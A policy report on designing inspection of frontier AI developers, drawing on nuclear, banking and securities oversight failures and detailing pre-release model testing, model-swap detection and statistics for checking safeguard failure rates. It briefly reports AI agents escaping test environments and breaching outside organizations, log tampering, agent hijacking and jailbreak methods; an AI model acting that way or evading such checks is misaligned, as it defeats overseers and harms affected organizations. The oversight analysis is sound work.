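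Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the reactor's cooling water, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, judged that a burst lining would probably have led to a meltdown if the backup safety systems had also failed.

The NRC nearly caught the problem months earlier. After another plant found cracked tubes, the agency asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31, 2001, or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March. It presented its past inspections of the reactor head as adequate, although boric acid deposits had hidden part of the head from view. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

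FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. It paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution, after the NRC had fined it $5.45 million, and juries convicted two of its employees. The duty of accuracy gave the government grounds to punish the false statements, but it didn't prevent them, and the NRC relied on them.

The resident inspectors could have contradicted the company. They knew that boric acid had built up on the head and clogged air monitors, and in 2000 someone at the plant had shown one of them the rust and acid on the head. GAO found that the inspectors did not understand what these signs meant, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. NRC officials told GAO that even with a full report, the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern.

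Inspectors at an AI developer would face a harder version of this problem, because far fewer people know the early signs of trouble. A gap in an agent's activity log might be a storage fault or the sort of tampering that METR found at OpenAI. An inspector who had studied that case would know to compare the log with the network records. The office would need a file of past incidents from every developer, and inspectors would need to study it before their first visit.

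The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout the years when the corrosion was probably growing. The rating rested partly on inspections that had missed the leak, and it led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. An AI office should give every developer some randomly timed inspections that a good rating cannot reduce.

The NRC also let the plant keep running. It had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff adapted guidance for changes to a license. Their risk estimate was too low, according to GAO, but it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC did not explain its decision in writing for more than a year. The Commerce Secretary could also have to decide without guidance under the July AI bill, which lets the Secretary suspend a model even if the department has not published a method for judging the danger.

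An NRC task force later made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. By 2004 the agency had required more thorough examinations of reactor heads and trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion. The auditors complained that these steps mostly guarded against a repeat of the last accident. The NRC rejected their advice to find better ways of spotting plants whose safety was declining for other reasons.

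### Cuts to nuclear inspection in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has since begun to inspect less. In July 2025 it told inspectors to check the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved further changes. Together with proposed cuts to security inspections, these changes would reduce the standard program by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). That would leave roughly 1,250 hours a year at a typical site. Each plant keeps two resident inspectors, but the agency will do more inspections remotely and document fewer minor findings.

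In *Staff Requirements*, Herrera (2026) told Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff that a 175-hour team inspection of each plant's engineering will take place every three years rather than every year. The same memo describes the agency's focus as shifting "from oversight to licensing". In early April the commissioners also approved changes to security inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that yearly security inspection hours would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170. By 2028 operators will run the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, and the NRC will only observe.

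A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order pushed the agency toward these cuts, but it also had evidence to support them. Reactors now shut down unexpectedly about half as often as in the early 2000s, and the yearly number of events that could have led to an accident has fallen by about 60% in 25 years, according to King. An AI office couldn't responsibly start with a light inspection program on the grounds that the AI industry had performed well, because nobody has measured that performance.

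One of the changes directly affects disclosure. Inspectors used to follow a separate procedure to check the performance indicators that operators report. The staff proposed to drop it and move its important parts into other inspections, partly because it had produced very few findings. But a check that finds little may be unnecessary, or it may be why operators report carefully. The NRC will struggle to tell which until it has gone without the check for some time. A new AI office could inspect a random selection of its developers' disclosures and compare them from the start with those it didn't inspect.

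### What bank examiners can see

A bank examiner may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and staff under oath, without a warrant or a subpoena. Most banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. Each of the largest has its own team of examiners who work on it all year, often from offices inside the bank, and read board papers and risk reports as the bank produces them. The July AI bill has no equivalent. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside developers come closest, although their main job would be testing models.

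Permanent examiners have an advantage over visiting ones when a company changes quickly. If they had watched the hypothetical developer prepare its framework in January, they would notice in April that the danger threshold on the biological-weapons test had moved, while a visitor would see only the new threshold. But examiners who stay a long time can grow too comfortable with the people they supervise, so regulators often rotate staff.

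Bank examination findings are secret. A bank may not publish its own report, and the public normally learns of a problem only if the regulator takes formal action. This secrecy makes banks more candid and keeps a critical letter from starting a run on deposits. The NRC, by contrast, publishes most of its inspection reports after removing trade secrets.

An AI office would be better off with disclosure rules closer to the nuclear model. It would have to withhold details that could help someone steal weights or build a weapon. But it could disclose that a developer had, for example, 12 unresolved findings, the oldest nine months old, without the risk of a run that a similar disclosure about a bank could create.

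Banks can also show privileged legal advice to their supervisors without having to disclose it to others. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to one government agency gives up the privilege entirely, so people suing the company can demand the document too. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has good reason to refuse to share such documents. Congress removed this risk for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. A related provision lets federal agencies share such material with one another on the same terms.

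This would be valuable at an AI developer. After a serious escape, the most honest account of what went wrong may be a memo to the company's lawyers, and OpenAI already faces lawsuits and state subpoenas over its safety practices. An AI statute could say:

> A person who gives privileged material to the Under Secretary does not waive the privilege as to anyone else. The Under Secretary may share the material with other federal agencies on the same terms.

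The clause would not force a developer to hand anything over. Bank supervisors maintain that their examination power already entitles them to privileged papers, but some banks dispute this, so an AI statute should specify whether the office is entitled to them. One drawback of the protection is that a state attorney general or an injured person could not get the memo from the office. The protection works best alongside a rule that the safety reviews a framework requires are not privileged.

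### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology companies and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Unlike the inspectors at Davis-Besse, the bank's supervisors had recognized and recorded many of its weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 open safety and soundness warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the credit union group CCUL. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When supervisors did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to get the bank to fix them.

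In the most common kind of warning, supervisors tell a bank's board to correct a problem and report back. A slow response carries no automatic penalty. Supervisors can escalate to a formal enforcement action, which takes much longer to prepare. The Federal Reserve began work on one in August 2022 and had not finished when the bank failed, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a news story archived by News Sniffer. The story adds that the official reviews partly blamed the delay on a change in supervisory culture under Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve.

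The bank had also changed the assumptions in its risk model so that the measured risk fell, though it still held the same bonds. A developer could do something similar by raising a danger threshold in its framework after a model had crossed it. The disclosure would still be accurate, and an inspector who compared only the score with the new threshold would find nothing wrong. The office should require developers to report every change to a threshold or test method, along with the result under the old one.

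An AI statute could also set a deadline for correcting each problem the office finds, say 60 days, after which daily penalties start unless the office grants an extension in writing. Someone at the office would then have to sign off on any further delay without penalties. The deadline matters more for AI than for banking because a model may be on the market for less than a year.

Because the warnings were confidential, depositors and members of Congress did not know that 31 were still open at Silicon Valley Bank and could not ask why. The Federal Reserve published more than two dozen of the confidential documents with its review, CCUL noted, but the bank had closed seven weeks earlier.

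### What *Cuomo v. Clearing House* left to the states

Banking law also has the clearest precedent for how preemption could limit a state's ability to check disclosures. The National Bank Act of 1864 gives the federal government nearly exclusive "visitorial powers" over national banks. The term comes from a king's right to inspect the corporations he had chartered.

In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated whether national banks charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more for mortgages. He sent several banks letters asking for unpublished lending data "in lieu of subpoena", meaning that a subpoena would follow if they refused. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and a banking trade group sued to stop the inquiry. The OCC argued that states could neither demand the records nor sue to enforce their own fair-lending laws.

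In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may sue national banks under state laws that federal law has not displaced. But a state attorney general may not subpoena a national bank on the office's own authority, because demanding records outside a lawsuit is a form of inspection. Justice Scalia wrote that a visitor, the legal term for a supervisor with inspection powers, may inspect the books "at any time for any or no reason", while a state that sues must satisfy a judge first. The Congressional Research Service's *Cuomo v. The Clearing House Association, L.L.C* (2011) summarizes the decision as barring states from using administrative subpoenas or any other form of administrative examination.

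A state can still get records through a lawsuit, but it needs enough facts to survive the bank's motion to dismiss. Spitzer had some because federal law requires lenders to publish mortgage data by race, and the data had shown a gap. A state attorney general who suspected a false AI disclosure would have no such public data. If the disclosure omitted something, such as an unreported escape, the state might have no facts to plead.

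The July FRONTIER Act would leave the states in a similar position, able to sue under their general laws but possibly unable to subpoena test records. For national banks, however, Congress replaced state inspection with federal examiners who can see everything. The July bill would take away the states' power to require test results and outside audits without giving any federal official the right to inspect developers.

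If Congress wants preemption anyway, banking law offers a partial remedy. State auditors may review a national bank's records to enforce unclaimed-property laws if they have reasonable cause to believe the bank has broken them. An AI bill could include a similar exception, allowing a state to demand test records when it has specific grounds to doubt a published result.

State inspection would not be enough by itself. Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter, so the limits in *Cuomo* did not apply and state examiners had full access. After the bank failed, California's regulator admitted that it, too, had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. A second inspector is more useful when the first has missed something or is unwilling to look, as may happen after a change of administration.

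### Securities examinations

The SEC may conduct reasonable examinations of a broker's required records "at any time, or from time to time," according to the statute's text on Justia. Congress gave the agency the same power over investment advisers' records in amendments that CustomsMobile dates to 1975. Examiners usually send a list of documents and a date, review what arrives, question staff and then write to the firm about any violations. They need no subpoena, and refusing them is itself a violation, so the SEC can penalize a firm that refuses without first asking a court to enforce the request.

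The power covers only firms that must register. When examiners want records from a broker's customer, they must ask the customer to hand them over voluntarily or get a subpoena. An AI law modeled on this power would therefore need to list cloud providers and testing contractors as well as developers.

The SEC cannot examine every adviser and broker each year. Its examinations division had 1,079 staff at the end of fiscal 2024 and lost 14% of them over the next year, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The agency was forecasting a significant decline in the share of advisers and brokers it examines, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), which expected more examinations by correspondence. An AI office overseeing perhaps eight large developers would not need to choose among thousands of firms.

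### The Madoff examinations

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known trading firm in New York and a more secretive business investing other people's money. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff told clients that the firm was trading shares and options for them, and sent them statements listing trades that never happened. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

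The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business before his fraud came to light, the agency's inspector general testified (Kotz 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 reasons for suspicion. The agency conducted three examinations and two investigations related to the business but never verified the trades with an independent source.

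Several times, the SEC came close to checking Madoff's records with third parties. In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which shares, but got them from Madoff instead. In December 2003 another team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005 a bank that Madoff had named told the SEC that the account had no recent transactions, but the supervisor who received the reply did not pass it on to the examiners.

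Madoff expected to be caught in 2006 because he had given SEC investigators his account number at the depository. He thought one phone call would end the fraud, but nobody called. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, the ABA Journal reported.

In the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts hired by the office compared Madoff's paperwork with the depository's records, a check the examiners had skipped. They chose 14 large American stocks and one day, January 26, 2005. Madoff's paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares of those stocks. The depository's records showed 90,200 in his firm's account, and most of those probably belonged to its ordinary trading business. The comparison would have caught him even if the examiners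 had suspected something else.

The SEC teams that examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005 both came mainly from the side of the agency that oversees trading, and they concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of customers' orders. Neither team included anyone experienced in confirming that a client's investments existed. The two offices did not know about each other's examinations until Madoff mentioned them. When he gave contradictory answers, examiners asked him to explain and accepted his explanations. They also ignored two complaints that his auditor was not independent, a warning for any system that relies on private auditors.

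The failed examinations themselves did some harm. Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them the SEC had examined his firm. A developer could use a clean inspection in the same way. Inspectors should publish what they did and did not check, so that nobody mistakes a review of the access logs for a finding that the model is safe.

The report made 37 recommendations, and the SEC's examination office agreed to all of them. One would make examiners verify a sample of transactions with an outside party whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud. Another would give them direct access to the trading databases. An AI office could immediately adopt outside verification for training computation. It should get the usage records from the cloud provider, even if the developer offers a copy, because the SEC made the mistake of accepting Madoff's copy of his records in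 1992.

For most other AI disclosures, no depository exists. Every share trade involves another party and leaves a record at a clearing house, but a developer's test of its own model may leave no record outside the company. Officials with model access could rerun the tests behind claims 2 and 3. For claims 4 and 5, Congress would have to create an independent record, for example by requiring developers to send a digital fingerprint of each day's access logs and incident tickets to an outside custodian. A developer could still write a false ticket, but inspectors could tell if it later changed a true one.

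### What these regulators rely on that an AI office would lack

The three systems depend on conditions that took decades to develop. The table compares them with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Banks | Securities firms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to lose | Operating license | Charter and deposit insurance | Registration | No federal license |
| Agreed standards | Engineering codes and operating limits | Accounting rules and capital ratios | Prescribed records of trades and accounts | Each developer mostly sets its own |
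| Career inspectors | At least two residents per plant, plus regional specialists | Permanent teams at the largest banks | About 1,000 examiners | A small evaluation center, CAISI |
| Money from industry | Fees cover most of the budget | Fees on supervised banks | Fees on trades offset the budget | None yet |

A license gives a regulator leverage mainly in everyday dealings. Regulators seldom revoke one, because closing a power plant or a bank hurts its customers. But a bank that wants to buy a competitor needs its supervisor's approval, and a plant owner needs the NRC's permission to change how the reactor runs, so both have reasons to answer questions quickly. The July bill's yearly registration would give the Under Secretary little leverage, because the form asks for hardly anything the office could refuse. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would give an office much more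 leverage.

The lack of agreed standards is probably the hardest gap to fill. An NRC inspector can compare a measured leak with a written limit, but an AI inspector who finds that a model helped a novice with 30% of the steps in making a pathogen has no official limit to compare that with. The office could still begin without a full set of standards, by checking whether a developer had reported its own results accurately and followed its own framework. Standards for how a test must be run could come next, and limits on what a model may do could wait until the tests were better.

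Hiring enough inspectors looks easier than the table suggests because there are so few frontier AI companies. If the office spent as many hours on each of eight developers as the NRC's program required at a typical plant before the cuts, it would need about 16,000 inspection hours a year. Sixteen inspectors would be enough if each had 1,000 hours a year for direct inspection after training, preparation and writing reports. At $300,000 each, including overhead, they would cost $4.8 million a year, about a third of CAISI's appropriation.

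The office would struggle to find 16 people who understand large training runs and will accept government pay. It could pair a few such specialists with experienced bank or nuclear inspectors, who know how to follow a record through a company and recognize an evasive answer. The teams that examined Madoff show why it needs both. They had plenty of access but lacked experience in verifying account balances and recognizing the signs of fraud.

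Fees would give the office a steadier income than yearly appropriations, and a few million dollars is trivial for companies that spend billions on AI. But fees would not protect the office from politics. The SEC's fees on trades offset its budget, yet GAO found that the agency lost about 18% of its employees in fiscal 2025, most of them through departure incentives. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of inspections per developer in the statute, so that an administration that wanted fewer would have to ask Congress to change the law.

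## Testing the model before release

Officials can check claim 2 (the biological-weapons score) and claim 3 (the 2% safeguard failure rate) by running the model. How much they learn depends on which version they get, how deeply they can examine it and how long they have to test it.

### Levels of access

Outside testers have mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model text and read its answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough, because testers who can also study a model's internals and retrain it find flaws they would miss by only asking questions. Testers also need the developer's documents to interpret the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes broader access easier to write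 into law by treating access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, since a developer can grant one and withhold another.

| Level of access | What the tester can do | Claims it helps check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as a customer would, with the filters on | 3 |
| Interface with safeguards removed | See what the model can do when it does not refuse | 2 |
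| Reasoning and logs | Read the model's working and the records of the developer's own tests | 2 and 3; partly 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | 2 |
| Internals and weights | Study the calculations inside the model and count its weights | 2 and 3; partly 1 |

The public interface suits claim 3, which is about the product as customers get it. Officials should use ordinary accounts, because a developer could apply stricter filters to accounts it knew belonged to the government. This level of access is nearly useless for claim 2, because the model would refuse many of the questions. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

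To check claim 2, officials need a version trained not to refuse, running without the separate programs that screen requests and answers. If the developer only reduces the safeguards, the model may still avoid answering some questions, and each unanswered question counts as wrong and lowers the score.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions about pathogens correctly, and its reasoning shows that it abandoned another 25 because they seemed dangerous. It could probably have answered well over 30 correctly. The developer's test logs show how many times the model attempted each question, and searching them might also reveal an escape that bears on claim 5.

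Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but does not show. It also shows how easily someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals. However, careless fine-tuning can damage a model, so a low score afterward is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The deepest access lets testers see the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. They can use these numbers to calculate which changes to a request would get past the safeguards, which is much faster than guessing. Developers worry most about theft at this level. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This level of access seems a sensible upper limit for routine government tests.

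Even shallower access can reveal trade secrets. A tester may be able to work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A developer has reason to object, but the number of weights is also one of the two figures needed to check claim 1 by the six-operations-per-weight rule.

Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the risk. Ordinary queries might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might call for partial access to the model's internals. Full access would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result. A statute could take a similar approach by requiring access to a version without safeguards for every new frontier model, and deeper access whenever a test score approaches the danger threshold.

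### Notice, time and a secure place

An office cannot test a model it does not know about. A duty to give notice 30 days before release would miss models that the developer uses only internally, so the better trigger is the end of the main training run or the first internal use, whichever comes first. The European Union's AI Act sets an even earlier trigger, requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 training operations or learning that it will. But with early notice, the developer may hand over an unfinished version, and further training can make the final one much more capable.

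Outside testers get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days with a model before release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too short for some tests, even if nothing goes wrong. If a test needs 3,000 runs of an agent, each lasting half an hour, the runs alone take more than six days at ten at a time. If the developer allows only five at a time, they take nearly two weeks. A rule on testing should therefore set a minimum speed of access as well as a number of days.

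In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework with a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. The deadline would also reward a developer for sending a faulty login on the first day, since CAISI would lose testing time. The evaluation period should start when CAISI's access works and pause whenever it fails.

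Tests of weapons knowledge may use classified questions, so they need rooms, staff and computers cleared for classified material. Tests of hacking ability also need reliable isolation, because the test itself can cause an incident. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic admitted its agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organizations. ITPro has also linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" at a testing company, Irregular. A government office could make similar mistakes. If the office tests the model on the developer's servers, the weights don't have to be moved, but the developer may be able to read the questions.

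### Showing that the tested model is the released one

A developer could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it sells. The simplest check is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights during the test and another of the weights on the machines that serve customers after release. If the fingerprints match, the weights are the same.

A mismatched fingerprint proves less than a matching one, because developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the fingerprint but may barely affect the answers. Even matching weights do not settle claim 3, because a safeguard may be a separate filter or a set of standing instructions. To check that claim, officials also need fingerprints of the filters and settings.

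Without access to the machines, officials would have to judge the model from its answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of companies that secretly swap the models they sell, found no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. A provider can swap the model on only some requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies swaps on a small share of requests as the hard case to detect. If a provider diverts 1% of requests to another model, an average of two in 200 test requests will reach it, and there is a 13% chance that none will.

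According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing checks either accuse honest providers that have made permitted changes or miss modified versions of the claimed model. Making the comparison looser or stricter doesn't solve this. The paper's proposed method takes a list of permitted configurations and checks whether any one of them explains all the answers. An office could write that list into its test agreement, so that developers know which changes they can make without a new test.

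Special hardware offers stronger proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner alter it, then signs a statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to use one to tie a test result to fingerprints of the model and the test. This keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the auditor, and customers can later check that their answers come from the audited model. But providers must agree to set this up, and Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient before anyone relies on them for very large computations. For now, it is probably more practical for an inspector with a right of entry to take the fingerprints of the model and the test in person.

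### Repeating the developer's tests and adding new ones

Officials should first repeat the developer's test exactly, with the same questions, settings, number of attempts and grading. If the scores differ by more than chance would produce, the developer should explain why. Officials should then change one condition at a time. Suppose the danger line is 50 out of 100 and the developer reported 38, allowing one attempt per question. If officials allow ten attempts and count a question as solved when any of them succeeds, the model might score 56. Claim 2 would still be true, but readers could learn little from it about what a patient user could do.

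Repeating the developer's test cannot show whether the developer prepared the model for those questions. It might have trained the model to avoid answering them, either deliberately or by including them in its safety training. Using new questions solves this problem, but a higher score may only mean that the new questions are easier. Officials can check by trying both sets on an older model. If the older model scores 30 on both sets, while the newer model scores 38 on the developer's questions and 55 on the new questions, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

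Secret test questions do not stay secret for long if officials run them on a developer's servers. The office should keep some questions unused and replace questions regularly, which is expensive when only a few specialists can write them. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or even weapons-related abilities, so the first official tests for some risks will be experimental.

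### Checking the 2% failure rate

Suppose officials suspect that the true rate in claim 3 is 5%. They send fresh requests of the same kind as the developer's and count how many get through. They want only a 5% chance of a false alarm, which would mean accusing a developer whose rate really is 2%. They also want an 80% chance of noticing if the rate is 5%, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula treats the count as if it followed a bell curve:

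n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim and an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate of 5%. In 190 requests, officials should see about four failures if the claim is true and nine or ten if the failure rate is 5%. The formula sets the threshold at seven failures.

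With counts this small, the bell curve slightly underestimates the risk of error. An exact calculation shows that an honest developer would reach seven failures about 9% of the time. To meet both targets, officials would need to send about 230 requests and set the alarm at nine failures, which is still a small test. Smaller differences are harder to detect, and telling a 3% rate from a 2% rate would take about 1,400 requests.

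Checking a claim of a very low failure rate also takes many requests. If the developer claimed a rate below 0.1%, officials would need about 3,000 requests without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence, because a model with a rate of exactly 0.1% would pass that many in a row only 5% of the time. If the model failed once, they would need about 4,700 requests in total.

All these figures assume that the requests are independent. Officials who thought of 19 requests and worded each one ten ways would have 190, but a filter that blocks one wording will often block the others. If the correlation between results for different wordings of the same request were 0.5, the 190 would be equivalent to about 35 independent requests.

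The choice of test requests matters more than their number. Suppose the safeguards fail to stop 0.5% of crude requests and 15.5% of skilled ones, such as those disguised as a vaccine researcher's questions. With the same safeguards, a test set that is 90% crude gives a failure rate of 2%, while an even mix gives 8%. Testing a million requests in the first mix would make the 2% figure very precise, but it still wouldn't show how the model does against a skilled attacker. Officials should therefore set the categories before testing and report a rate for each.

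Grading errors can also distort the measured rate. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a true rate of 2% will be measured as almost 3%. The same grader should mark both the developer's answers and the new ones.

A rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who searches for one method that works and then reuses it. In June 2026, the US government warned of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as only a potential, narrow jailbreak, ITPro reported. To settle the dispute, officials would have needed to try the method on many kinds of dangerous request and see which ones the models then answered, rather than send more random requests.

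### Reporting and retesting

The developer should get the results first, with enough detail to fix what the testers found. A public report can leave out the test questions and attack methods, but it should state which version the officials tested, what level of access they had, how many days they spent and how many attempts they made. Without those details, people may take "tested by the government" as an endorsement, as some investors did with the SEC's examinations of Madoff. Reports also fail if they arrive after customers have started using the model.

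Developers keep changing their products after release. A looser filter or a new tool, such as the ability to run code, can make an old test result obsolete without any change to the weights. Rerunning the 230 requests after each such change would take little effort, while the full weapons test could wait until the model has had further training or shows a large gain in ability. A developer might split one large change into ten small ones, each too minor to require the full test. Officials can catch this by comparing each version with the last one that had the full test, instead of the one just before it.

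### What CAISI tests and what it may publish

In the United States, CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. CAISI announced the other three on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remain unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

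In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI's testing had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control about half the time.

The public now sees less of CAISI's work. The Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders therefore can't compare CAISI's results with what developers publish, and CAISI has no duty to do so itself.

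The center's position in the government is also weak. Transformer notes that a third of its funding for 2026 comes from a temporary loan and that no law obliges developers or other agencies to listen to it. In April the White House removed the center's newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator in that position could be pressured to treat one company too leniently or another too harshly. A statute could reduce this risk by giving the center's head a fixed term and requiring a published summary of every test.

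### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of new models before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it largely as a cybersecurity measure. Agencies use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure. Public release usually comes later still, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

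Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May because he worried it could get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS News reported. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly set up the classified tests. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors, and proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

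The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign users, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days before, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The controls ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro.

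The government next asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. On June 26, the company released a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on July 8.

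The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on many other issues, but OpenAI's statements support the paper's account of the GPT-5.6 launch. The paper's stronger objection is that no public rule limits the government's discretion, so officials could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's.

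The administration met its August 1 deadline for a testing framework but would not disclose the contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview given to others, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

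The order is of little use to a disclosure administrator. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so it would not check the score in claim 2, and the administrator could not use a classified result to correct a false report publicly. But the events of June suggest that developers will quickly give the government early access when a release depends on it.

### The UK institute's access

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to compel access either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. This might be partly because the US government limits what CAISI can share. The institute has also published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

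The institute depends on developers to grant access voluntarily. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the launch on September 1, 2026, although similar US organizations got access, ITPro reported, citing the Financial Times. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and the company had given no reason by the time the story appeared. British officials feared a wider protectionist trend among US companies. In the same period, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. An agency without legal powers can do excellent work on the models it receives, but it cannot choose which ones it receives, and a developer with a result to hide has the most reason to refuse access.

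### The European Union's binding powers

The European Union has made access compulsory. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through three main articles.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can do this when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the Union.

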